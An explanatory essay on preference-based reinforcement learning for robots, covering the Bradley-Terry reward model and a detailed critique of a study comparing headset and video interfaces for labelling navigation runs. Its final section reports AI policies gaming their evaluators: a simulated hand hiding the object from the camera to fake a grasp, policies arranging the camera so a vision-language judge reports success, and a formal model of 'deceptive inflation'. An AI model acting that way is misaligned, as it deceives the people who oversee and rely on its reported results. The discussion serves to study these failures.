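# How the way human preferences are elicited changes what robots learn from them

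## How a robot learns from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots using people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of the robot's behaviour, and training adjusts the robot's control program to collect as much reward as possible. In the preference-based version, people compare recordings of the robot, a second program estimates a reward function that would account for their answers, and the robot trains on that estimate. Chatbot developers use the same technique on written answers and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

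The people who answer see the robot on a screen, in a headset or through a camera at a particular height, and they answer a question worded in a particular way. If the display, camera height or wording changes their answers, it also changes the estimated reward, and the robot may move differently as a result.

### The loop

A robot's control program is called its policy. It turns sensor readings into motor commands, and at first it may act at random. Engineers run the policy in a simulator or on a real machine and record each complete run, called a trajectory. They often cut these runs into clips of a second or two, called segments. In a query, a person called the labeller sees two recordings and picks the better one.

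After collecting a few hundred answers, the engineers fit a reward model to them. This is usually a neural network that takes the robot's state and action at one moment and outputs a number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the total of those numbers. The robot moves differently under the adjusted policy, so the labellers compare new recordings, and the engineers use their answers to correct the reward model and train the policy again. Some systems do this only once, on a fixed set of recordings.

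### Why not write the reward by hand

Social navigation, or driving a robot through a space that people also use, shows how hard it is to write a reward by hand. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) trained a small wheeled robot in simulation with a hand-written reward of six terms: a bonus for reaching the goal and penalties for elapsed time, collisions, running out of time, paths that cross themselves and jerky motion. Each term is sensible, but none covers how closely the robot passes a bystander without hitting them. An engineer could add a seventh term for distance, but would then have to decide how many seconds of delay ten centimetres of space is worth, and whether that trade-off is the same when the robot passes behind a person. De Heuvel and colleagues kept the hand-written reward, with a weight of 0.8, and gave the remaining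 0.2 to a reward model fitted to people's choices.

Rewards are even harder to write by hand for robots that move through crowds. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hand-written reward may get a robot around one pedestrian but fail when the robot should follow the lanes that a moving group forms. In its method, a program rather than a person labels each pair of segments, so the work has no bearing on how people answer comparisons. The program uses fixed rules to choose the segment without a collision and otherwise, usually, the one that made more progress towards the goal. These rules may be a hand-written reward in another form.

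In manipulation, where a robot handles objects, quality is often easy to see but hard to specify. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, taught a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. A peel's thickness can be clearly defined geometrically at any one point, but its evenness and continuity depend on human perception. One expert supplied all the labels by scoring recordings against a rubric, so the study is evidence that rewards are hard to write, but it doesn't test pairwise comparison. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a small anecdote that compares written rewards with pairwise comparisons. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for a simulated robot's backflip, while about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, produced a flip that the researchers found more elegant.

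### From a choice to a reward

The step from answers to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward that the model predicts at time $t$, when the robot is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. Adding these up over segment A gives its predicted return:

$$\hat R_A=\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A)$$

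The chance that a labeller prefers A to B is then a logistic function of the difference between the two returns:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A}+e^{\hat R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)}}$$

If two clips have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and the chance that a person prefers the clip with the higher return approaches 100% as the gap grows. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. This approach assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, and other researchers have proposed alternatives to that assumption.

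To fit the reward model, the engineers adjust it until its predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For one query it is

$$L=-\big[\,y\ln P(A\succ B)+(1-y)\ln P(B\succ A)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose A and 0 if the labeller chose B. A tie can enter as one half. The training program adds up the loss over all queries and looks for the reward function that makes the total smallest.

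Suppose the current model predicts a return of 1.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The gap of 0.7 gives a 67% chance that the labeller prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.668, or 0.40, if the labeller chooses A, and −ln 0.332, or 1.10, if the labeller chooses B. Training on a choice of A widens the gap, while training on a choice of B narrows it. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.33 in size for A and 0.67 for B, so a single label that contradicts the model's prediction pushes the gap about twice as strongly as one that confirms it.

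The two pulls balance when labellers choose A 67% of the time. With many answers to the same pair, a flexible reward model therefore learns the gap that reproduces the observed share. If a different camera angle lowered the share choosing A to 40%, the fitted gap would fall from 0.7 to about −0.4, and training would push the policy towards B, even though neither recording had changed.

### The 2017 method and a present-day descendant

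Riad Akrour and colleagues published early versions of training from comparisons in 2012 and 2014, for small problems where the designer coded the relevant features by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks and applied the method to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom. This paper is the usual starting point for the modern method, and the formula and loss above come from it, in slightly different notation.

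"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested learning from comparisons on Atari video games and eight simulated robot tasks, including a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". Contractors read a short task description and then watched pairs of clips, which lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots. They could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. Answers took three to five seconds on average. On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 answers came close to those trained on the true reward. But the human-feedback results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the eight robot tasks.

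Several of their design choices bear on what a label can carry:

- They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent scores.
- They removed the penalty for large motor torques from the original tasks, since a person watching a clip cannot see torque.
- They assumed that in 10% of cases the labeller answers at random. In the worked example this lowers the predicted 67% to 65%. It softens the effect of stray errors, but random errors have no direction, and a display that tilted many answers the same way would not fit the allowance.
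- They kept asking throughout training. When they collected all the answers at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the game Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies.

The loop is still used, including on physical robots. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a robot arm to fold shorts, put toast on a plate, set a table and place a cube in a chosen bowl. People watch two videos side by side, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from their choices, the policy trains again, and its new runs supply the next round of videos. Table-setting took 100 demonstrations, 270 recorded runs and 325 compared pairs. Labellers now judge each pair on several named criteria, such as speed or carefulness, instead of giving one overall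 verdict as in 2017. The policy also learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given the scores that behaviour received, and the operators then ask it for high scores, whereas the 2017 policy searched for high reward by trial and error.

### The conditions around a query

Elicitation conditions are everything about how a query is put to the labeller: the display and viewpoint, the wording of the question and the available answers, the order and length of the clips, the instructions or training beforehand, and the length of the session. Published systems differ in most of these. In *Residual Reward Models*, for instance, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to judge a simulated window-opening task and to avoid ties, so that every query would yield a decision.

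| System | Display | What the labeller compares | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two video clips | Segments of 1.5 seconds (robot tasks) | Either clip, tie, can't tell |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | Headset, overhead video or first-person video | Whole runs, one after the other, without replay | A or B |
| Cao and colleagues | Two animations side by side, each with its total reward above it | Short segments | Left or right, ties discouraged |
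| Torne and colleagues | Two videos side by side | Whole runs | Either run, or equal, on each criterion |

Instructions vary just as much. In 2017, contractors comparing clips of the hopper were told to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For the ant, they were told to judge first whether the robot was upright. Human answers trained the ant better than synthetic answers computed from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the instruction to prefer an upright robot, but they did not test that explanation by running the task with a different instruction.

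Many published studies avoid the effects of elicitation by using no human labellers. When Cao and colleagues moved on to a physical arm, they trained its policies on labels that a program had computed from the task's true reward. Such experiments can show that a learning algorithm is efficient, but not how headsets or wording affect people's answers, because a program that reads the true reward has no viewpoint and doesn't get tired.

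### The assumption of a stable preference

The Bradley-Terry formula includes only the two segments being compared, with no term for the display, the question or the time of day. Using it therefore means assuming that a label reflects a stable preference, one that the person would express again under a different display or question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this assumption as typical of preference learning and contrasts it with evidence from psychology that presentation and context shape the preferences people express, and that fatigue can make their choices less reliable.

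Some recent evidence against the assumption comes from language models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings for cases where one person had given clearly different scores to closely similar items, and found that these inconsistencies were systematic. The finding is a reason to check robot labels for the same problem, but because the people were rating text, it doesn't show how often robot labels would have it.

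Robots add a further gap between what the labeller sees and what the reward model receives. In the navigation data of de Heuvel and colleagues, each choice is paired with laser-scanner readings, the positions of the goal and the person, and the robot's speed commands, but the labeller saw a moving picture. If the picture made a run look more cautious than it was, the reward model could only learn to associate that apparent caution with something in those data.

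### Reliability and validity

An answer can fail in two ways that need different remedies. One is that it can be unreliable, meaning that the same person answers the same query differently when asked again. Torne and colleagues describe a case where this may well happen. In one run the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses a spatula and drops the toast. Asked which run is better overall, a labeller could choose the first one day and the second on another, without having changed their mind about hygiene or dropped toast.

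Validity is whether the answer reflects what the person would want of the real robot. A labeller can be consistent and still give invalid answers. In OpenAI's 2017 work, for example, a simulated gripper moved between the camera and an object and only appeared to grasp it. A labeller might approve that clip every time they saw it. Repeating a comparison under the same conditions can therefore reveal unreliable labels but not invalid ones. Detecting invalid labels requires checking them against a better view of the robot, ideally the robot itself.

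The usual measure of reliability is repeat agreement, the share of queries that one labeller answers the same way twice under the same conditions. Random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study outside robotics, ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement fell to 59% where they had at first preferred one answer only slightly.

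People sometimes answer the same comparison differently when asked again. This doesn't by itself contradict the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as partly random. If a labeller chooses A with 67% probability, independently each time, two answers will match only about 56% of the time. A change of display is a problem if it lowers agreement below what repetition alone would give, or shifts the answers in one direction. De Heuvel and colleagues showed each participant the same 25 pairs of robot runs in three interfaces, and the answers matched about 70% of the time between any two interfaces. Each pair appeared only once per interface, so there is no same-interface agreement rate to compare with that figure.

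## Headset, overhead video and first-person video compared

De Heuvel and colleagues did not include that same-interface check, which limits most of what their study can establish. It is still the most direct evidence on how a display affects what a robot learns. They collected answers in the three interfaces and trained a separate policy on each set. They expected that the interfaces would feel different to use, that people would prefer different runs in them, and that the resulting robots would drive differently. The evidence for the first expectation is good, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker than their conclusions suggest.

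### The runs and the three views

The simulated robot, a TurtleBot, drove through an open space with large and small boxes and one person standing still. The simulator placed the boxes at random and put the start, the goal and the person close together.

A comparison needs two different routes through the same scene, but a deterministic policy always takes the same one. The navigation study therefore used the method from *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024), which trains several policies for the same task with a training term that pushes them to behave differently from one another. For each query, a program picked two of the study's four policies and ran both from the same start to the same goal, past the same boxes. The program discarded any run in which the robot hit something or crossed its own path. This produced 500 queries, and each participant received a sample of 25.

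Because of that filter, both runs in every pair reached the goal without crashing, and many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between. Agreement would have been higher under any display if some pairs had included an obviously bad run.

Participants wearing the headset watched from the simulated person's position, marked on the floor by a transparent blue cylinder, and answered by pointing at one of two floating boxes. The first-person video showed the scene from the same position on a desktop monitor, with a camera that turned to follow the robot. "First-person" here means the bystander's view, not the view from the robot's camera. The overhead video showed the whole route from above, with the person represented by a wooden mannequin. None of the views marked the start or the goal.

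The interfaces differ in several ways at once. Moving from first-person video to the headset changes depth perception, field of view, image quality and the method of answering. Moving from first-person to overhead video changes the camera position and adds a visible human figure. If answers differ between two interfaces, the study cannot show which of these changes caused the difference.

Each participant completed three blocks, one per interface, in random order, with the 25 queries reshuffled for each block. Thirty-two people took part for 15 euros each, and the researchers excluded one after technical problems. The remaining 31 gave 75 answers each, or 2,325 in all. Their mean age was 24.6, and 21 were men. On a seven-point scale, they rated their experience with virtual or augmented reality at an average of 3.1 and their experience with robotics at 3.6. A session lasted about an hour.

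### How people rated the interfaces

After each block, participants answered ten questions on a seven-point scale. For each question, the researchers tested whether ratings differed among the three interfaces. If they did, the researchers compared the interfaces in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons.

Answers to seven of the ten questions differed between the formats, always in favour of the headset. Participants felt more confident in their evaluations with the headset than with either video. They also found it more immersive, more fun and less boring than both, and a more natural way to give preferences. Compared with first-person video, it made preferences easier to express and gave a clearer understanding of the space. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce a difference in about one question in twenty, so it is unlikely to explain seven out of ten.

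At the end of the session, participants ranked the interfaces without ties. The headset came first for 81.2% of them on usefulness in rating the robot's behaviour and for 90.6% on intention to use. Overhead video ranked above first-person video on both questions, and nobody put first-person video first on intention to use. The rankings for ease of use showed no significant difference. The two percentages correspond to 26 and 29 people out of 32, not 31, so the rankings may include the participant whom the researchers excluded, though one person would not change the result.

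These results are good evidence of how the interfaces felt to use, but weak evidence of the quality of the labels. Participants knew which interface they were using, and de Heuvel and colleagues suggest that fun may explain why so many wanted to use the headset. People can also feel surer of a judgement without being more accurate. The researchers could have tested this by adding a question with a known answer, such as which of the two runs came closer to the person. The simulator records that distance exactly, so they could have checked whether the extra confidence came with greater accuracy. On spatial understanding, where a headset might be expected to do best, they found a significant advantage over first-person video but report none over the overhead view.

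### How often the answers matched

For each participant, the researchers counted how many of the 25 queries received the same answer in two interfaces, then averaged over participants. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the standard deviation that chance alone would produce if all participants had the same underlying rate of agreement and each answered 25 queries.

| Interfaces compared | Mean agreement | Standard deviation between participants | Standard deviation expected from chance |
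|---|---|---|---|
| Headset and overhead video | 69.2% | 9.6 points | 9.2 points |
| Headset and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points | 9.3 points |
| Overhead and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points | 9.4 points |

With 31 participants, each mean has a margin of error of roughly four or five points either way, so the order of the three figures is not meaningful. Participants changed about as many answers between the overhead and first-person videos as between either video and the headset, even though both videos ran on the same monitor and participants answered them in the same way.

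The three disagreement rates also show how often participants gave the same answer with all three interfaces. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who changed their answer on a pair must have answered differently with exactly one interface, which produces a disagreement in two of the three comparisons between interfaces. The rates of 30.8%, 31.4% and 33.0% add up to 95.2%, so participants changed their answer on half of that, or 47.6% of pairs. They gave the same answer all three times on the other 52.4%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

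By the same arithmetic, the headset gave the odd answer on 14.6% of all pairs, overhead video on 16.2% and first-person video on 16.8%. If only one interface distorted people's judgement, its percentage should be clearly higher than the others, but the three are close. Either all three interfaces shift answers in different directions to about the same extent, or much of the disagreement has little to do with the interface.

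De Heuvel and colleagues also took the standard deviations as a sign that participants varied considerably in how much the interface affected them. The comparison of the headset with overhead video doesn't support this, because its standard deviation of 9.6 points is almost exactly what chance would produce among identical participants. The interpretation is more plausible for the two videos, where the standard deviation of 14.2 points is well above the chance figure. Some people may answer much the same from above and from eye level while others do not, or some may be less careful throughout.

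### How much of the disagreement could be noise

The researchers conclude from agreement of about 70% that preferences change between interfaces. Without knowing how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again on the same interface, they cannot rule out ordinary inconsistency. A simple model shows the size of this problem.

Suppose that a participant has a settled preference within every pair, and that each label misreports it with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two labels for the same pair match if both are right or both are wrong. Repeat agreement is then

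$$r=(1-e)^2+e^2$$

With $e=0.19$, this gives 0.656 + 0.036, or 69.2%, the same as the observed agreement between the headset and overhead video. A participant who misreports 19% of the time would therefore produce the published figure even if the interface had no effect.

Now let the change of interface reverse the underlying preference on a share $q$ of the pairs. Where it leaves the preference alone, the two labels match with probability $r$. Where it reverses the preference, they match only if exactly one of them is a mistake, which has probability $1-r$. Between-interface agreement is therefore

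$$(1-q)\,r+q\,(1-r)$$

Setting this equal to 0.692 and solving for $q$ gives

$$q=\frac{r-0.692}{2r-1}$$

The size of the interface effect depends entirely on a number that nobody measured:

| Labels that misreport the preference | Repeat agreement in one interface | Preferences the interface must reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 31% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 26% |
| 10% | 82% | 20% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 11% |
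| 19% | 69.2% | 0% |

If people misreport 10% of their labels, the interface must be reversing about a fifth of their preferences, which would be a serious problem for anyone training a robot. If they misreport 19%, the interface need not be reversing any. Both error rates are plausible when people make a close choice between two acceptable routes.

Guessing leads to the same uncertainty. Suppose participants had firm, stable preferences on some pairs and guessed at random on the rest. Random guesses match half the time, so guessing on 62% of the pairs would produce the published figure. That share seems high, but participants couldn't answer "equal" and had to choose even when they saw no difference.

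Little outside evidence helps in choosing between the rows of the table. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% repeat agreement on chatbot answers. If that rate held for robot runs, it would account for all the disagreement. But the participants in the navigation study gave all their answers within an hour and were judging moving pictures instead of text, so they might well have been more consistent.

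Participants also saw every pair three times in an hour, so some may have recognised a pair and repeated their earlier choice, which would raise agreement. Others may have changed their minds as they gained experience with the task, which would lower it. Random block order prevents experience from favouring one interface on average, but a person whose preferences shift during the session still produces disagreements, which are counted as effects of the interface.

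The model also oversimplifies by treating every preference as equally easy to reverse. A change of display would more plausibly reverse close calls, which people also answer inconsistently when nothing changes. The table is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Repeating a few queries within each block would have clarified the effect more than any refinement of the model, though how many repeats a study needs is a separate calculation.

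De Heuvel and colleagues recommend using one interface throughout data collection, partly because pooling labels from different interfaces could mix inconsistent preferences. Their data do not show that ignoring this advice would do harm, but it is easy to follow and sensible even if the interface effect turns out to be small.

### Which way the answers moved

The agreement figures count changed answers but don't show how the chosen runs differed. For each pair on which a participant had chosen differently in two interfaces, the researchers therefore compared the two chosen runs. They measured length, duration, average speed, total turning, human clearance and the "area under the path", which is smaller for more direct routes. They expressed each measure relative to the spread among the runs that the participant had seen, and averaged within each participant before averaging across participants.

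On these pairs, participants chose shorter and more direct runs on video than in the headset, and the runs they chose on video sometimes passed closer to the person. In the headset, they seemed more willing to accept a detour that gave them more room. They also tended to choose more direct runs in the overhead video than in the first-person video.

This is the most suggestive finding in the study, because noise alone should not push the differences in one direction. If people make mistakes equally often in both interfaces, mistakes that favour the longer run are equally likely in either, and the differences should average about zero. A consistent difference in one direction would be evidence of a real effect.

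The researchers deliberately did not test the lean for statistical significance, because they had not controlled how the two runs in a pair differed, so it is unknown whether the lean is consistent. The lack of control is a good reason not to claim that clearance, length or curvature caused the change. A run that swings wide of a person is usually also longer and more curved, so the six measures are not independent evidence. But it is a less convincing reason for not testing the lean itself. With 31 participants, one could count how many leaned towards longer runs in the headset and how many leaned the other way, then test whether such an uneven split would be likely by chance. The paper's conclusion nevertheless presents the direction as a finding, without the earlier caution.

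Even a significant lean could mean either that the headset changes what people want or that one interface produces more mistakes. Suppose people prefer the more direct run in 70% of pairs, whichever interface they use, but misreport 10% of their preferences on video and 25% in the headset. Their choices in the two interfaces would then match 70% of the time, close to the observed rate. When the choices differed, the headset choice would be the less direct run in 60% of cases, even though the headset had not changed anyone's preferences.

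If both assumptions are reversed, people truly prefer the wider route in 70% of pairs and make more of their mistakes on video. The headset answer still favours the wider route in 60% of disagreements. The published results are the same in both cases, but an engineer should trust the video in the first and the headset in the second. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know how reliable each interface is on its own and what people want from the real robot. This study did not address whether headset answers match those given beside a physical robot, so it does not establish the headset as the standard, even though using the headset feels closer to being there.

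### Three reward models, three policies

For the last part of the study, the researchers split the labels by interface and trained three reward models, each a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 units. Each model used answers from all 31 participants, so it reflects a group average. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one policy per reward model for 500,000 time steps, weighting the learned reward at 0.2 and the hand-written one at 0.8. They chose these weights by trial to keep training stable.

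The learned reward has enough influence to change a route, even with a weight of 0.2 and a range of only −1 to +1, compared with −10 to +20 for the hand-written reward. The learned reward counts at every step, whereas the hand-written reward takes its extreme values only at rare events such as reaching the goal. After weighting, the learned reward can add or subtract up to 10 points over a run of 50 steps, while the best single moment of the hand-written reward adds at most 16.

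The researchers also trained a baseline policy without any preference reward, and tested each of the four policies on 1,000 runs in random scenes.

| Average over 1,000 runs | Headset labels | Overhead-video labels | First-person-video labels | No preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Collided | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
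| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Time steps taken | 49.1 | 49.5 | 55.9 | 50.0 |
| Total turning | 3.2 rad | 3.1 rad | 4.1 rad | 2.8 rad |
| Area under the path | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Human clearance | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Average speed | 0.51 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0.51 m/s |

The headset and overhead policies are alike on most measures, reaching the goal equally often, over the same distance and in almost the same time. The overhead policy takes a somewhat more direct route and passes 13 centimetres closer to the person, a difference a bystander might notice. Both differences match the preferences in the labels. The overhead policy also passes 5 centimetres closer to the person than the baseline does, so training on people's preferences did not always make the robot keep farther away.

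When participants judged a pair differently in the headset and on first-person video, they tended to favour shorter and more direct runs on the first-person video. Yet the policy trained on first-person labels takes the longest and most roundabout routes of all. Compared with the headset policy, its paths are half a metre longer and take 1.4 seconds more, and the area under the path is about 55% larger.

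This is hard to explain as an effect of the labels. All three reward models were trained on the same 775 participant-and-query combinations, and the headset and first-person labels differ on only about 243 of them. Any difference between the two policies must therefore come from those 243 labels or from randomness in the training. On average, the labels favour shorter routes, but the policy took longer ones.

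One possible cause is how reward models treat time. If the researchers fitted the reward to clips of equal length, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, then adding the same amount to the reward at every step would change the policy without changing any of the predicted choices. A small reward at every step encourages a robot to take longer, while a small penalty encourages it to hurry. Two sets of labels with nearly the same content could therefore produce one fast policy and one slow one. De Heuvel and colleagues do not examine this, so it remains a guess.

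Chance in the training is at least as likely an explanation. Reinforcement learning starts from random settings and explores at random, so two policies trained on the same reward can end up driving differently. The researchers report only one policy per interface and no repeated training runs. Their 1,000 test runs measure precisely how each of these four policies behaves, but not how a second policy trained on the same labels would behave. If, for example, five policies trained on headset labels ranged from 4.8 to 5.5 metres in path length, the result for first-person video would be unremarkable.

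Even the differences between the four trained policies are sometimes too small to interpret. The researchers credit the first-person policy with the lowest collision rate, 4.9% (49 collisions), compared with 5.8% (58 collisions) for the headset policy. If the two sets of scenes were independent, two policies with the same true collision rate would often differ by this much.

They also describe the preference-trained policies as smoother and more aware of obstacles than the baseline, based on four example scenes. The averages offer little support for this, since the baseline turned less than the other three policies and collided slightly less often than the headset and overhead policies. The claim that the headset policy has the best balance of efficiency and safety rests mainly on its clearance from people, which is 8 centimetres more than the baseline's. No participant watched the finished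 policies drive, so there is no evidence that people would prefer the robot trained on their headset answers.

The researchers showed that three policies trained on three sets of labels behaved differently, and they conclude that the interface affected the robots' behaviour. But three policies trained on a single set of labels might also have behaved differently.

### The data and later work

De Heuvel and colleagues presented the study at IROS, a robotics conference, in 2025. Their laboratory's page for the paper links to code and includes the abstract, in which they promise to release the dataset publicly. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. In a 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Bonn, *Learning Personalized and Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, de Heuvel restates the finding that the interface affects user experience, preference consistency and the resulting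 policies.

The dataset contains the labels, the robot's sensor data, the videos and the scene layouts. Another group could use it to test whether the disagreements lean in one direction and to train several policies on each set of labels, but could not use it to measure repeat agreement.

One could partly work around this without recruiting new participants. The researchers drew each participant's 25 queries from the same pool of 500, so if the draws were independent, two participants would share one or two queries on average, or about 580 across all 465 pairs. On these shared queries, one could compare how often two people agree when both use the headset with how often they agree when one uses the headset and the other watches video. Ordinary mistakes would lower both figures about equally, so if people agreed noticeably more when using the same interface, the interface would be moving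 their answers in a common direction. This method would miss effects that differ from person to person.

Earlier work on headsets in robotics mostly concerned controlling robots rather than judging them. De Heuvel and colleagues cite an experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues in which people planned a mobile robot's actions. Task performance was better with a keyboard and mouse, but virtual reality led to fewer collisions. This is a reason to expect displays to matter, but people use the picture differently when steering past a table than when deciding which of two routes looked more considerate.

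*FlowPRO* (2026) uses a headset in a different way to collect preference data. An operator watches a physical robot work and steps in when it makes a mistake. The robot rewinds to a point just before the error, and the headset shows the camera image from that moment so that the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then demonstrates the correct movement with handheld controllers. The demonstration and the robot's failed attempt form a preference pair, with the demonstration marked as preferred.

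Operators do not compare two recordings in *FlowPRO*, so the headset cannot bias a comparison as it might have in the navigation study. It could still affect how well the operator restores the scene and how the operator moves. *FlowPRO* describes the procedure as independent of the device and names a desktop controller and a hand-guided copy of the robot arm as alternatives, but this does not establish that operators would give the same corrections with each device.

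*HALO* (2025) is also about navigation, but its labellers look through the robot's camera and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot can turn left or accelerate. The method converts the answers into a ranking of possible actions and fits a reward to it with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. The labellers see what lies ahead of the robot, whereas participants in the Bonn study saw the robot approach from a bystander's position. A reward learned from the robot's view could easily give less weight to how people feel when the robot passes close by.

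## Camera view, depth and hidden events

Some camera views leave out information the labeller needs. On video, a gripper resting against a glass looks much like one squeezing it almost hard enough to break it. The labeller still has to answer, so they guess at what the video doesn't show, and the guess enters the reward model's training data as a preference like any other.

### What a picture leaves out

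A camera records the direction of each point in a scene but not its distance. In the simplest model of a lens, a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres away appears in the image at position

$$x=\frac{fX}{Z}$$

where $f$ is a constant of the camera. Doubling both $X$ and $Z$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so every point along one line of sight lands on the same spot. Viewers judge depth from indirect cues instead, such as shadows, the size of familiar things and which object covers which. These cues are often weak at the distances that matter to a robot hand. Suppose a cup stands 100 cm from the camera and a gripper hovers in front of it, 90 cm from the camera. The gripper looks about 11% larger than it would beside the cup. A labeller watching a clip of 1.5 seconds could easily miss that, but the gripper is 10 cm short of the cup. A headset restores some depth by showing each eye a slightly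 different picture.

A robot's own body can also block the camera's view. An arm reaching into a cupboard hides the cup it is holding, and a gripper's fingers fill much of the picture from a wrist camera. Moving an external camera closer shows the fingers better but may leave the elbow, and anything it knocks over, out of the frame. Other events are too brief to see, such as a latch releasing between two frames, or too slight, such as a switch flipping and changing only a few pixels.

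Force is even harder to judge from video, because a camera shows only its effects. Christiano and colleagues left motor torque out of the task, which was reasonable for a simulated hopper, but someone training a robot to handle eggs can't leave force out.

### The hand in front of the object

The best-known example of a misleading view comes from OpenAI's 2017 work, in which a simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object instead of grasping the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case among other anecdotes about AI systems, attributes the failure to the single camera perspective. The gap between hand and object would have been obvious from the side. OpenAI's researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to estimate, and wrote that this addressed the problem.

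The post includes an animation but no figures for how many labels were wrong, or how often the robot really grasped the object before and after the change. The case is good evidence that this failure can happen, but weak evidence of how common it is or how well depth lines work in general. Lines that show where a hand is would not show whether its fingers are gripping the object or just touching it.

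### Why training makes the error grow

Random errors in people's judgements mostly average out over a large dataset, but a misleading camera view leads people to make mistakes that all favour the same behaviour, and the policy can learn to produce more of that behaviour.

Suppose 2% of the early clips show the hand in front of the object, and labellers mistake all of these for grasps. In a fixed set of clips, this would be a small error. But the reward model scores the false grasp as highly as a real one, and the false grasp is easier because the robot doesn't have to close its fingers at the right moment or keep the object from slipping, so training makes it more frequent. It might appear in half of the next batch of clips and nearly all of the batch after that, even though the labellers are as careful as before.

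Asking people more questions using the same camera view adds more labels with the same mistake. Giving the reward model the exact positions of the hand and object doesn't help either, because it can learn to distinguish a real grasp from a false one only if the labels for the two differ.

Most measurements of this process come from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can replace human labellers. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. When GPT-5 or one of two Gemini models supplied the estimates, many of the failed policies received high estimates even though they almost never completed the task.

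The researchers also reviewed 100 runs by hand and sorted the errors. False reports of success were the largest group of GPT-5's errors, at 42%, and made up 38% of Gemini-3-Pro's. The models sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for one holding it. Some policies learned to arrange the objects or the camera so that the judge would report success. A robot with a wrist camera can change the view because the camera moves with its arm.

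### Judging runs from incomplete evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical study of labellers who see only part of what matters. In its model, a labeller watches a recording, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges the recording by its expected value under that belief.

Write $G(s)$ for the true value of a run $s$, $o(s)$ for what the labeller sees of it, and $B(s'\mid o)$ for the probability that the labeller gives to run $s'$ after seeing $o$. The value of the run as it appears to the labeller is

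$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

The labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model's logistic formula, but with apparent values in place of true ones. A reward model fitted to enough of these choices recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, and the policy learns to maximise it.

The labeller can be wrong in either direction:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s))$$
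$$E^-(s)=\max(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

$E^+$ is how much the labeller overestimates the run, and $E^-$ is how much they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues average both over the runs that a policy produces, then compare the policy with the one that is truly best. They define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy increases the average overestimate and also looks better to the labeller than the best policy does. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.
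- Overjustification means that the policy reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true value. It gives up some performance to show the labeller that it has done well.

Their own examples involve an assistant that installs software and a labeller who reads its log. The same arithmetic works for robots.

A robot that should pick up a cup can illustrate deceptive inflation. A real grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. A real attempt works 60% of the time, and when it fails, the labeller can see the cup still on the table. The robot can also hold its hand in front of the cup, which always looks like a grasp. A labeller who has never thought of this trick values every apparent grasp at 10, so they value real attempts at 6 on average and the trick at 10, although the trick is actually worth 0.

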